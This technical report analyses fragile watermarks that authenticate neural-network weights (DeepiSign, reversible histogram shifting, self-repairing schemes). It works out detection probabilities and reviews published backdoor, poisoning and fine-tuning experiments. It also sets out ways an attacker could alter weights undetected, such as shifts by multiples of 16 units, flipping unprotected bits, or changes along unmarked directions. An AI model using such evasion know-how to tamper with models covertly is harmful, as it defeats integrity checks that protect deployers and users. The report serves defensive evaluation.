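A scheme that locates damage to a block has to give each block its own mark, and small blocks have room for only a few bits. If a block holds s hidden bits and a change scrambles them, all of them still match with probability 2⁻ˢ, which is 1 in 256 for eight bits. Retraining would almost certainly still show up somewhere, but an edit confined to one block is more likely to escape detection.

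### Reversible embedding

In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (2021), Guan, Feng and colleagues argued that an integrity mark shouldn't permanently alter the network it protects. In their scheme, Bob can remove the mark and recover the original weights exactly. They first presented it in October 2020, five months before Abuadbba and colleagues presented DeepiSign.

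Alice starts by choosing weights that matter little. She runs a set of images through the network and records the average output of each channel (the output of one filter) in a chosen layer. For each channel, she sorts these averages into bins and computes the entropy

entropy = −Σ p_r log p_r

where p_r is the share of images in bin r. A channel with low entropy responds in much the same way to most images, so it probably contributes little to telling them apart. Alice uses the filters with the lowest entropy.

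She then takes two digits from each weight (the second and third significant digits in the experiments), keeps the weight's sign, and adds 128 to make the number positive. She can treat the resulting whole numbers like the pixels of an image. She finds the most common value and makes room just above it by adding 1 to every larger value up to the next unused value. This technique is called histogram shifting. A small example shows how six weights can hide the bits 1, 0, 1.

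| Original weight | Two digits | Plus 128 | After embedding | Marked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01374 | 37 | 165 | 166 (hides 1) | 0.01384 |
| 0.02371 | 37 | 165 | 165 (hides 0) | 0.02371 |
| 0.01392 | 39 | 167 | 168 | 0.01402 |
| 0.04375 | 37 | 165 | 166 (hides 1) | 0.04385 |
| 0.05352 | 35 | 163 | 163 | 0.05352 |
| 0.03383 | 38 | 166 | 167 | 0.03393 |

The most common value is 165, and no weight has the value 168. Alice moves 166 and 167 up to 167 and 168. Then she goes through the weights whose value is 165, leaving the value alone to hide a 0 and adding 1 to hide a 1. Bob reads every 165 as a 0 and every 166 as a 1. No other weight can have the value 166, because Alice moved the original 166s to 167. He then subtracts 1 from every value from 166 to 168 to recover the original weights. Each change is one unit in the third significant digit, or at most 1% of the weight.

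Bob also needs Alice's settings, including the order of the channels and the position of the digits. She writes these into the lowest bits of the layer's weights. The bits they replace can be recovered too, because she first saves them at the beginning of the mark.

For the integrity check, Alice computes a SHA-256 hash of the entire original model and hides it in one layer. Bob extracts the hash, restores the original weights, hashes them and compares the two hashes. This avoids the circularity because he hashes the model as it was before Alice added anything. The hash covers every weight, unlike the hash in the DeepiSign schemes.

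Guan and colleagues base their security argument on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but Eve could still alter the restored weights and hide a new hash in them. They mention encrypting the mark, which would prevent this as long as Eve didn't have the key. But keeping the key from Eve is hard to reconcile with their example, in which Alice publishes the model for others to download and check.

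They tested the effect on accuracy with five image classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With marks in the last three layers, AlexNet and ResNet152 each lost 0.1 percentage points and VGG19 was unchanged. MobileNet fell 0.6 points, from 76.8% to 76.2%, although the paper's summary puts the effect below 0.5 points. In all five cases the restored weights matched the originals exactly. To test detection, they hid a hash in the last convolutional layer of ResNet152, then modified or erased weights in various places. The check caught every change, as one would expect from SHA-256.

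It is unclear how much the method can hold. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking*, found room for only 1,969 bits in 198,656 weights, about 1%. The second and later significant digits of a weight are distributed fairly evenly, so no value is much more common than the rest. Guan and colleagues, however, report hiding 88,474 bits in 128 channels of a VGG19 layer. Those channels have 589,824 weights, so 15% of the weights would need to share a single value, which seems unlikely. A capacity of 1% would still be more than enough for one hash.

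Qin and colleagues propose a different reversible method. It starts from two interleaved grids of numbers, one for each bit value. With a step size of 1, the grid for 0 contains −0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and so on, and the grid for 1 contains 0.25, 1.25, 2.25 and so on. The ordinary version of this technique moves a number s to the nearest point Q on the grid for the desired bit, which loses the original value. Qin and colleagues move it only part of the way:

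s′ = αQ + (1 − α)s

With α = 0.8, hiding a 1 in the weight 0.40 changes it to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.28. The nearest point to 0.28 on either grid is 0.25, which is on the grid for 1, so Bob reads a 1 and recovers the original weight as (0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25)/0.2 = 0.40. Every weight can hold a bit this way, which gives about a hundred times the capacity measured for histogram shifting.

The method is less convincing as an integrity check. Bob has to restore the weights and compare them with the original model, but if he had a trustworthy copy of the original, he wouldn't need a mark. Qin and colleagues also give a simpler criterion, under which a model passes only if the bit error rate of its mark is zero. But in one of their experiments, a marked model that nobody had attacked had a bit error rate of 0.0005, or about two wrong bits in a 4,264-bit mark, so it would have failed.

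### Locating and repairing damage

A customer who learns only that something has changed has to download the whole model again. For a device in a vehicle or a remote sensor, identifying the altered part would help, and repairing it on the device would be better still.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues extended histogram shifting by dividing the network into blocks and embedding a hash tree, according to a survey by Gao and colleagues. To build a hash tree, Alice hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains at the top. If one block has changed, Bob can find it by following the mismatches down from the top, which takes ten steps for 1,024 blocks. To limit the loss of accuracy, Huang and colleagues chose where to embed using HRank, a model compression method that estimates which filters matter least. Space could be a problem for such a tree,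 since the 1,969 bits that Qin and colleagues fit into a network would hold only seven full SHA-256 hashes.

To repair damage, Bob needs a copy of what he has lost. In 2022 Zhao and colleagues borrowed self-embedding from image watermarking, a method in which the model carries a reduced copy of itself. They replaced the 12 lowest bits of every 32-bit weight with authentication bits, which show which blocks have changed, and reference bits, which hold information for rebuilding them. The copy covers only the higher bits, so writing it into the lower ones doesn't invalidate it.

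Replacing 12 bits changes a weight by less than 0.05%. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, this had no measurable effect on the small networks LeNet and AlexNet, but lowered the accuracy of the 50-layer ResNet50 from 73.93% to 73.62%. They say the scheme detects all tampering, traces it to a block and partly restores performance. According to the survey, how well the scheme locates and repairs damage depends on how Alice divides the weights into blocks.

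### Twenty hidden bits in every weight

The scheme that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2023, and published in a journal in 2024, locates damage to individual weights. They keep only the 12 highest bits of each 32-bit weight and use the other 20 for the mark:

- The top 11 bits contain the sign, the eight exponent bits that set the size of the number, and the first two bits of the fraction. These are the bits Bob can restore.
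- One adaptive bit helps to recover lost accuracy.
- The next 11 bits link the weight to its neighbour. (Gao and colleagues give this field eight bits in one passage, but the total only comes to 32 if it has 11.)
- The last nine bits are a check on the preceding 23.

Alice shuffles the weights of a layer with a secret key and joins the ends of the list to form a ring. She computes each link from the top bits of two neighbouring weights:

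link_i = top_{i−1} ⊕ top_i ⊕ key

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Applying it twice with the same value cancels out. So if the nine-bit check shows that weight i is damaged, Bob can get its top bits back from the next weight in the ring:

top_i = link_{i+1} ⊕ top_{i+1} ⊕ key

The recovered weight has the right sign and is off by at most about 20%, because only two bits of the fraction survive. Recovery fails if the next weight is also damaged. When Eve damages a random share q of the weights, Bob therefore permanently loses a share q², which is 4% of all weights if she damages 20% and 25% if she damages half. This fits the experiments, in which Gao and colleagues replaced randomly chosen first-layer weights with random values and restored what they could. In the three larger networks, recovery worked well up to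 about 20% damage. The small LeNet declined more gradually and collapsed only at around 90%.

Overwriting 20 bits per weight does much more harm than overwriting 12, especially in deep networks, where small errors accumulate from layer to layer. The adaptive bit is meant to compensate for this. For each layer, Gao and colleagues compute how the network's error responds to each weight, set the adaptive bit to move the weight in the direction that reduces the error, and keep the new settings if accuracy improves.

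| Network | Original accuracy | After hiding 20 bits per weight | After setting the adaptive bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 97.65% | 97.54% | 97.82% |
| AlexNet | 97.49% | 97.63% | 98.63% |
| ResNet18 | 71.89% | 64.16% | 72.06% |
| ResNet50 | 73.93% | 58.27% | 74.01% |

The last column is probably too favourable because the algorithm uses accuracy on the test images to decide which settings to keep, so some of the gain may not carry over to new images. Still, recovering nearly 16 points in ResNet50 with one bit per weight is impressive.

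The claim of 100% detection is harder to accept. Gao and colleagues put the chance of missing a damaged weight at about one in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, which assumes that the 11 link bits and nine check bits are independent. The two sets of bits aren't independent, at least with the check they suggest, which treats the first 23 bits as a whole number and takes the remainder after division by 512. Since 512 is 2⁹, the remainder is the last nine of those 23 bits, and all nine are link bits.

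The adaptive bit therefore has no protection. Eve could flip it in any weight, changing the weight by between 6% and 12.5%, and both checks would still pass. She could also reverse the sign of every weight in a layer, because each link combines two signs and the reversals cancel. Neither attack needs a key. The experiments used random replacement, which disturbs all the bits of a weight at once and so wouldn't reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues allow for other hash functions, and a keyed one covering all 23 bits would fix it.

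Repair doesn't always require a copy inside the weights. In 2021 Li and colleagues kept check bits in a separate memory and, when a block failed the check, set its weights to zero. Gao and colleagues describe this as a way to restore performance after attacks that flip a few well-chosen bits. It works without the original values because a weight set to zero usually does less harm than a wildly wrong one.

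### Newer schemes and language models

*GHCW* (2025) presents a white-box mark for self-repair that uses compression. It reportedly allows recovery when up to 70% of a model's parameters have been tampered with, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. Compression makes sense because, at 70% damage, the intact weights must contain enough information to rebuild the rest, so the stored copy has to be much smaller than the model. The recovered weights are presumably approximate, and an owner who could download a fresh copy would prefer to do that.

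Most recent watermarks written into the weights of language models are robust ones for proving ownership. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on weight watermarks for these models as limited, and proposes one to withstand fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights) and quantization, among other things. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets several contributors each add a watermark as a model is repeatedly adapted, so that all of them can later prove their part in it. Like NeuralMark, these schemes would not help Bob detect tampering.

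*BitFlipScope* (2025) presents a method for finding bits flipped in a language model by an attack or hardware fault. The method can trace the fault to a layer and even a bit if a clean reference copy is available, but otherwise only to a block, one of the large repeated units that make up the model. It doesn't hide anything in the weights. The paper also describes an earlier detector that uses a secret key to compute a short code from a network's most sensitive weights and repeatedly compares the code with a securely stored copy. That detector can detect an attack but can't identify the exact weights or bits involved.

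The older self-repair schemes would be difficult to apply to language models because they depend on spare bits. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Overwriting the 12 lowest bits, as Zhao and colleagues did in 32-bit weights, would destroy the whole fraction and most of the exponent. A single hash would still fit easily in reserved bits, since it needs only 256 bits in the entire model.

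The table compares the main designs.

| Scheme | What Alice hides | What the mark depends on | Locates damage | Repairs damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in reserved bits | One hash or authentication code | Every other bit of the model | No | No |
| DeepiSign | A message and its hash in each layer | The message, not the weights | To a layer | No |
| DeepiSign-G | A message and its hash | The message, not the weights | No | No |
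| NeuNAC | A digest in secret coefficients | Blocks of weights and the key | To a block | No |
| Guan and colleagues | A SHA-256 hash, removable | The whole original model | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | A hash tree, by histogram shifting | Blocks of weights | To a block | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Authentication and reference bits | The higher bits of the weights | To a block | Partly |
| Gao and colleagues | Links and checks, 20 bits per weight | Each weight, its neighbour and the key | To a single weight | Well up to about 20% damage |

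## What the mathematics says about the chance of detection

Because DeepiSign-G's hidden message doesn't depend on the weights, Bob notices a change only if it flips at least one hidden bit. Abuadbba and colleagues say that the chance of this depends on how many bits each block contains, and report near-perfect detection in their experiments, but give no formula. The probabilities and predictions below are this report's own calculations from their published settings, which are blocks of 2,048 weights, hidden bits in about 1% of the coefficients, and the lowest four binary digits as hiding places.

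Bob can mistakenly pass a changed model or reject an intact one. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes similar errors for watermarks that are simply present or absent. According to the survey, a designer can easily ensure that a marked network always shows its mark, but can't guarantee that an unmarked network never appears to have one. Similarly, Alice can prevent most false alarms in an integrity check, but she can't eliminate the chance of missing a change.

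### A single changed weight

If Eve adds δ to one weight, each of the 2,048 coefficients in its block changes by

±δ/√2048 ≈ ±δ/45

About 20 of these coefficients contain a hidden bit. If δ is large, each coefficient moves by many units, and the digit at the hiding place is about as likely to end up right as wrong. If the 20 bits behaved like separate coin tosses, Bob would miss the change with probability

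(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

The transform makes tampering easier to detect than hiding bits directly in the weights. If 1% of the weights held hidden bits, Eve would hit one of them only once in a hundred single-weight changes. Bob would notice only half of those hits, so he would miss 99.5% of such changes.

The figure of one in a million assumes exactly 20 bits in the block, but the key scatters the bits at random over the whole network. Some blocks get more than 20 and others fewer. The number in a block approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of

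λ = 0.01 × 2,048 = 20.48

A block with k hidden bits misses the change with probability (1/2)ᵏ. Averaging over all possible values of k gives

Σ e^(−λ) (λᵏ/k!) (1/2)ᵏ = e^(−λ) × e^(λ/2) = e^(−λ/2)

which is e^(−10.24), or about 1 in 28,000.

This is much worse than one in a million because the blocks with few bits account for most of the average. A block with ten bits misses one change in 1,024, and in a network the size of ResNet18, about 45 of the roughly 5,500 blocks have ten bits or fewer. Alice could avoid this with no downside by putting the same number of bits in every block.

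### Why the hidden bits don't flip independently

Both estimates assume the hidden bits are independent, which is a poor assumption when only one weight changes. Every coefficient then moves by the same number of units, as in the four-weight example, and if that number is a multiple of 16, none of the hidden bits change.

Other shifts flip some places more often than others. A shift of one unit always flips the lowest digit. It flips the second digit half the time, when there is a carry, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time. Since Alice picks among the four places at random, a shift of one unit flips an average of

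(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/4 ≈ 47%

of the hidden bits. If a shift flips a share f of the bits on average, the chance of missing it is e^(−λf). The table shows the results for several shifts in a block with d = 7, where one unit is 0.0000001.

| Shift of each coefficient, in units | Change to the weight | Hidden bits flipped, on average | Chance that Bob misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000045 | 47% | 1 in 15,000 |
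| 2 | 0.0000091 | 44% | 1 in 7,800 |
| 4 | 0.0000181 | 38% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.0000226 | 72% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 8 | 0.0000362 | 25% | 1 in 170 |
| 16 | 0.0000724 | 0% | Certain |

If Eve picks δ without taking this into account, the shift is equally likely to leave any remainder when divided by 16. Averaging over the 16 remainders gives a miss rate of 6.3%, or about 1 in 16, nearly all of it from multiples of 16. The realistic miss rate for a single changed weight is therefore more than 1,700 times the 1 in 28,000 that independence would give.

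Two details of the software could reduce the miss rate for very large changes. If Bob recomputes d from the largest coefficient and the change is big enough to alter d, he will misread the whole block. If the program stores a number's sign separately from its size, the lower digits can change when a coefficient crosses zero. Neither detail is likely to matter much when the shift is small compared with the coefficients.

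Bob becomes much less likely to miss the tampering as Eve changes more weights. If she changes two weights in the same block by unrelated amounts, half the coefficients move by the sum of the two shifts and half by the difference. Every digit stays the same only if the sum and the difference are both multiples of 16. Including the cases where the hidden bits survive by luck, Bob misses about 1 such change in 190. If Eve changes five weights in five different blocks, he misses about one in a million.

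The coin-toss model works well for retraining because retraining shifts different coefficients by almost unrelated amounts. With about 110,000 hidden bits in ResNet18, the chance that substantial retraining leaves them all unchanged is around 2^(−110,000), which is effectively zero.

Alice could remove most of the weakness for single weights by using a different unit for each marked coefficient. A change to a single weight would then shift the coefficients by different numbers of units, which would rarely all be multiples of 16.

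### Very small changes

Rounding hides any change to a single weight below about 0.0000023 in a block with d = 7. A change of 0.0000005, for example, moves each coefficient by only 0.11 units, so Bob never detects it.

The result would be different if Alice altered only the digits at the hiding places and kept the remaining decimals of every coefficient. The coefficients would then lie at all distances from the nearest rounding boundary, and a shift of 0.11 units would push about 11% of them across one. A little under half of those crossings would flip the hidden bit, so each bit would flip with a probability of about 5.2%. Bob would then detect the change with probability

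1 − e^(−20.48 × 0.052) ≈ 65%

Unless the coefficients are rounded during embedding, the hash check would raise false alarms. Saving the weights as 32-bit numbers moves the coefficients slightly, and some would cross a boundary without any tampering. For weights near 0.003, about 30 of the 110,000 hidden bits would be read incorrectly in an intact model, so the model would fail the check every time.

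The threshold for detection is sharp. Bob never notices a change of 0.0000022 to one weight, but he misses a change of 0.0000024 only about once in 15,000 cases.

Much smaller changes can be detected when many weights change together. Because the transform preserves the sum of squares, unrelated changes of typical size ε to all the weights in a block change the coefficients by a typical size of ε, without the division by 45 that applies when only one weight changes. If further training moved every weight by about 0.00000002, or a fifth of a unit, roughly 1% of the coefficients would move by more than half a unit, and about 600 hidden bits would flip across a network the size of ResNet18. An edit to a single weight could be a hundred times larger than these changes and still go undetected.

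The compromise over block size can now be put in numbers, for hidden bits in 1% of the coefficients and d = 7:

| Weights per block | Average hidden bits per block | Chance of missing a large change, if bits flip independently | Smallest detectable change to one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.64 | 73% | 0.0000004 |
| 256 | 2.56 | 28% | 0.0000008 |
| 1,024 | 10.24 | 1 in 170 | 0.0000016 |
| 2,048 | 20.48 | 1 in 28,000 | 0.0000023 |
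| 4,096 | 40.96 | 1 in 780 million | 0.0000032 |

When Eve changes a single weight, the improvement at the bottom of the third column is mostly theoretical. The multiples of 16 keep the miss rate at about 1 in 16 whatever the block size, so blocks larger than 1,024 add little. Larger blocks help more when she changes several weights, because the shifts are then less closely linked.

### The expected bit error rate

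The bit error rate is more useful for testing this theory than a pass or fail result, which provides little information. Its expected value has a simple formula.

Suppose someone changes a randomly chosen fraction p of the weights, each by a large amount. A block of n weights escapes entirely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If no weight in the block has changed, all its hidden bits are right. Otherwise each is wrong about half the time, so

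expected bit error rate = ½(1 − e^(−pn))

This formula holds even though the hidden bits are linked. The links make the number of errors in a block vary more, but the average stays the same as long as each bit is equally likely to end up right or wrong.

When the fraction of changed weights, p, is very small, the expected error rate in the hidden bits is about ½pn, where n is the block size. Hiding the bits directly in the weights would give only ½p, so the transform multiplies the number of errors by the block size. The rate levels off near 50% once most blocks contain at least one changed weight, which happens when p is well above 1/2,048 (about 0.05%). The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so two networks with the same block size should give the same results, apart from chance.

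### Testing the formula with random noise

The formula applies well to an experiment by Abuadbba and colleagues. They marked two image classifiers, ResNet18 and the larger DenseNet161, then added Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to small fractions of the weights. They then read back the mark and measured the bit error rate. The predictions in the table use n = 2,048.

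| Weights changed | Approximate number in ResNet18 | Predicted bit error rate | Reported for ResNet18 | Reported for DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 1 | 0.0102% | 0.0099% | 0.0084% |
| 0.0001% | 11 | 0.102% | 0.11% | 0.095% |
| 0.001% | 112 | 1.01% | 0.93% | 8.99% |
| 0.01% | 1,120 | 9.26% | 9.32% | 43.13% |
| 0.1% | 11,200 | 43.55% | 43.82% | 49.79% |
| 1% | 112,000 | 50.00% | 49.98% | 50.26% |

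For ResNet18, the formula matches the reported rates very well across five orders of magnitude, even though it has no adjustable constants. In the first row, changing a single weight produced about 11 wrong bits out of 110,000, and theory predicts about 10. The largest relative gap is in the third row, where the reported rate is 8% below the prediction. If the program chose each weight independently, the number of changed weights would typically differ from 112 by about ten, which is enough to explain the gap.

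The DenseNet161 results match the predictions only in the first two rows. From 0.001% onwards, the reported rates are close to the predictions for ten times as many changed weights (8.99% compared with 9.26%, then 43.13% compared with 43.55%). The results for 0.01% seem to appear beside 0.001%, and so on down the column. Abuadbba and colleagues don't explain the jump. A different block size can't account for it, because they used a maximum of 2,048 for every model, and larger blocks would have raised the first two rows as well. The most likely cause is a mistake in the table or in the fractions of weights that they changed, but only the original data could confirm this.

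They call the noise a minor modification, which is true of the number of weights changed but not of the size of the changes. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports standard deviations between 0.048 and 0.071 for the weights of 32-layer image networks. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is at least 14 times as large, so it replaces a weight with something close to a random number. It is also more than 400,000 times the smallest change that Bob can detect in a single weight when d = 7. The experiment therefore supports the formula for large changes but doesn't test it for subtle ones.

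The row with one changed weight is also weak evidence for the claim of near-perfect detection. Bob's check detected the change, but Abuadbba and colleagues report only one result for ResNet18 at this setting. A check that missed 1 change in 16 would still detect a single change 94% of the time. Testing fifty separate single-weight edits of a more realistic size would very probably have revealed a miss rate that high.

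### Zeroing the weights for one output

In another experiment, Abuadbba and colleagues tampered with a marked ResNet18 that classified traffic signs. The network's last layer has 512 weights and one offset for each class. They set all 513 values for the "Stop" class to zero, which made the network misclassify stop signs.

Predicting the bit error rate requires the total number of weights. The documentation of PyTorch, the software library that Abuadbba and colleagues used, lists 11,689,512 parameters for the standard ResNet18, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. Their traffic-sign dataset has 42 classes by their count, so the last layer is smaller and the total comes to about 11.2 million. The fraction of weights changed is then

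p = 512/11,200,000 ≈ 0.0046%

and the formula gives

½(1 − e^(−0.0936)) ≈ 4.5%

Abuadbba and colleagues report 4.34%. The standard model's larger total would give a prediction of 4.3%, so the agreement is good either way.

This result is more relevant to realistic tampering than the noise experiment, because setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own size. It also shows the value of shuffling. Without shuffling, the 512 adjacent weights would fit into a single block and could affect only about 20 hidden bits. Shuffling spread them across about 490 of the 5,500 blocks. About 30 of these blocks probably showed no errors, because the shift happened to be close to a multiple of 16 units, but Bob needs only one wrong bit to reject the model.

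### Twenty directions out of 2,048

The calculations so far assume that whoever changes the weights ignores the mark. A block of 2,048 weights is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and each coefficient gives the point's position along one direction. Only about 20 of these directions have a hidden bit. If Eve takes the mark into account, she can move the point any distance along the other 2,028 or so without changing any marked coefficient, as long as d stays the same.

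In the earlier example with a block of four weights, Alice hid one bit in the first coefficient, which is half the sum of the weights. If Eve adds 0.01 to the first weight and subtracts 0.01 from the second, the sum stays the same and so does the hidden bit. The second and fourth coefficients both increase by 0.01, but Bob doesn't read any bits from them.

In a full block with 20 marked coefficients, an attacker can keep all 20 constant while changing at most 21 weights, chosen freely. The changes must satisfy 20 homogeneous linear equations, and 20 such equations in 21 unknowns always have a nonzero solution. DeepiSign-G therefore links the weights only weakly by the standard of Gao and colleagues, who argue that a fragile mark should link them so closely that an attacker would have to alter all of them to keep it valid.

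A change made without the key is very unlikely to avoid all 20 marked directions. A change of total size L in a block (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) typically moves the point by about L/45 along each direction, including the marked ones. The scheme should therefore detect ordinary retraining reliably, even though Bob reads bits from only 1% of the coefficients.

Eve would need the key to find a combination of changes that cancels out in every marked coefficient. But she could aim for shifts by multiples of 16 units without the key, because their size depends only on the published design and on d.

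## Laboratory tests: retraining, poisoning and backdoors

If retraining shifts the coefficients roughly at random, it should leave about half of the hidden bits wrong. Abuadbba and colleagues tested this on both of their schemes, the wavelet version in 2021 and the Walsh-Hadamard version in 2024. They marked trained networks, attacked them and read the marks back, and every attacked network failed the check. Retraining changes the weights so much that a much cruder mark would also have broken, so these results, though believable, reveal less about the schemes than they seem to.

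### The cost in accuracy

In the 2021 experiments, Abuadbba and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They hid 8,192 bits in each layer and varied how many bits they overwrote in each chosen coefficient.

| Dataset | Accuracy before marking | 1 or 2 digits per coefficient | 3 or 4 digits per coefficient |
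|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.00% | 99.00% | 98.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.40% | 88.40% | 88.38% |
| ImageNet | 67.71% | 67.71% | 67.63% |

The accuracy losses are tiny. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a drop of 0.02 percentage points means two more mistakes. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, 0.08 points means 40. Abuadbba and colleagues still chose to overwrite only two digits, because they found that overwriting more changed the first decimal place of the rebuilt weights. That doesn't fit their settings, where overwriting three digits changes a coefficient by at most 0.0007, which would rarely affect a weight's first decimal place. It is also odd that three and four digits give identical accuracy on all three datasets, since the fourth digit roughly doubles the largest possible change.

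With two digits per coefficient, AlexNet, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 kept their accuracies of 79.51%, 81.80% and 74.25%. Abuadbba and colleagues also tested the four marked networks on six photographs from the internet, and every score matched the unmarked network's to a tenth of a percentage point.

The 2024 scheme makes much smaller changes and did not measurably reduce accuracy either. A face recogniser, a classifier of film reviews and a traffic-sign classifier each had the same accuracy, to two decimal places, before and after marking. Loss of accuracy is a concern for schemes that overwrite 20 bits of every weight, but not for these two.

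### Backdoors and fine-tuning in the 2021 tests

Abuadbba and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a red sticky note to training images, giving them a wrong label and retraining the marked network. On MNIST, a 0 with the note became a 3, and on CIFAR-10 a deer became a dog. In a separate fine-tuning attack, they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.0001 to 0.001 and kept the other settings the same.

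| Dataset | Bit error rate, no attack | After backdoor retraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 48–61% | 54–65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 52–61% | 57–71% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 46–63% | 61–71% |

All four architectures failed the check after both attacks. Abuadbba and colleagues give one range of rates for each dataset, so it is unclear whether the variation was between networks, layers or both.

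The attacks involved substantial training. The standard run lasted ten epochs, and the algorithm adjusted the weights once after each batch of 100 images. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that comes to 5,000 adjustments. The paper reports that accuracy did not fall after the backdoor retraining and rose slightly after fine-tuning, but it gives no figures for either result or for how often the backdoor worked.

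A third attack swapped the names of two classes: 0 and 3 on MNIST, deer and dog on CIFAR-10, and mouse and keyboard on ImageNet. A classifier's last layer produces numbered outputs, and a list gives each number a name. Swapping two names makes the system give wrong answers without changing any weight, so Bob should still read all the hidden bits correctly. The check detected the swap because the hidden message included a hash of the original class list, which differs from the hash Bob computes from the list he has.

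This is an ordinary hash check that uses the wavelet coefficients only to store the hash. It works well, but so would a hash of the list stored anywhere else that Eve can't change. The paper names SHA-256 as its hash function, but its example hashes have 128 bits, so Abuadbba and colleagues either shortened them or used a different function for this test. Either kind of hash would reveal two swapped labels.

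### Error rates above 50%

Many of the 2021 bit error rates are too high to be random. If each of 8,192 bits in a layer has an even chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the error rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8,192) ≈ 0.55 percentage points

Nearly every layer should therefore fall between 48.3% and 51.7%. A rate of 71% is 38 standard deviations above 50%. If Abuadbba and colleagues measured the rate on a much shorter message, the results would vary more. About half should still fall below 50%, but all three fine-tuning ranges start at 54% or higher.

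Small, uniform shifts in the coefficients could push the error rate above 50%. In the 2021 scheme, one unit is 0.0001 and each marked coefficient holds two hidden digits. If every coefficient moved by one unit, the lowest digit would always flip and the next would flip half the time, giving an error rate of 75%. But a shift by an even number of units flips at most one of the two digits, so a rate of 71% requires at least 84% of the coefficients to move by an odd number of units, and there is no reason for retraining to produce mostly odd shifts.

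Abuadbba and colleagues don't discuss the high bit error rates. The verdicts don't depend on them, but something about the measurement or the message remains unexplained. The 2024 results look much more like random errors, with no bit error rate above 50.4%.

### DeepiSign-G after a single batch

In the stricter 2024 tests, Abuadbba and colleagues read the mark after one batch of malicious retraining and again at the end of the attack. In the table, attack success means the share of trigger inputs that received the attacker's chosen label. For the traffic signs, which had no trigger, it means the share of stop signs that the network classified as 80 km/h signs.

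| Network | Stage | Accuracy on ordinary data | Attack success | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Marked | 77.84% | 0.20% | 0% |
| | After one batch | 74.79% | 1.50% | 48.90% |
| | After five epochs | 76.47% | 79.80% | 49.72% |
| Film reviews | Marked | 84.47% | 22.67% | 0% |
| | After one batch | 82.88% | 28.41% | 28.24% |
| | After two epochs | 83.45% | 99.38% | 49.58% |
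| Traffic signs | Marked | 98.60% | 0% | 0% |
| | After one batch | 98.58% | 0% | 40.56% |
| | After five epochs | 91.13% | 99.26% | 50.37% |

The face recogniser, VGG-Face, distinguishes 2,622 people. The attack on it, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017, doesn't require the original training data. The attacker picks a few neurons and designs a small patch that activates them strongly. He then makes substitute training images by adjusting random inputs until the network assigns them the labels he wants. Retraining on these images teaches the network to link the patch to one person. Abuadbba and colleagues retrained the network on the images Liu's group had released, with a square patch. After five epochs, it identified 79.80% of the faces with the patch as the actor A.J. Buckley.

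The film-review classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes text word by word in both directions. Abuadbba and colleagues inserted a trigger, a neutral sentence about having watched a 3D movie, into 500 negative reviews, labelled them positive and trained the network for two more epochs. Before the attack, the network already classified 22.67% of the negative test reviews containing the trigger as positive. These were probably ordinary mistakes, since its overall accuracy was only 84.47%.

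For the traffic signs, Abuadbba and colleagues swapped the labels of stop signs and 80 km/h signs in the training data. After this training, the network misread almost every stop sign and classified 98.57% of the 80 km/h signs as stop signs. The paper's text describes one extra epoch of training and says that accuracy stayed similar, but its results table lists five epochs and a drop of 7.5 percentage points. Most of the drop presumably comes from the two swapped classes, and an accuracy test would have caught the attack. The mismatch between text and table hasn't been corrected, as the preprint listing shows only the original version of 1 July 2024.

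Abuadbba and colleagues emphasise that they detected the face attack before the network had learned the backdoor. Such early detection is good evidence of sensitivity but has little practical value, because Eve would normally finish training before she replaced Bob's model. The traffic-sign result is more impressive. After one batch, two-fifths of the hidden bits were wrong, although accuracy had fallen by only 0.02 percentage points and the network hadn't confused any of the swapped pairs of signs.

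### Why retraining is an easy case

In its simplest form, each training step changes every weight according to

new w = w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is the learning rate. A weight stays the same only if its slope is zero or the change is too small to store. With η = 0.0001 and a slope of 0.01, the weight moves by 0.000001, which is ten units in a DeepiSign-G block with d = 7. The coefficients move by about the same amount.

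The bit error rates after one batch roughly indicate how far the coefficients moved. If the shifts follow a bell curve and are similar in every block, an error rate of 28.24% corresponds to a typical shift of about one unit, the traffic-sign result of 40.56% to just over two, and the face recogniser's 48.90% to about five. The largest coefficient in a block is between 10,000 and 100,000 units, so shifts that were very small by comparison ruined much of the mark.

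The film-review classifier may have had the lowest rate because it stores 100 numbers for every word in its vocabulary. These numbers can easily make up most of the weights in a small text model, and one batch produces non-zero gradients only for the words it contains.

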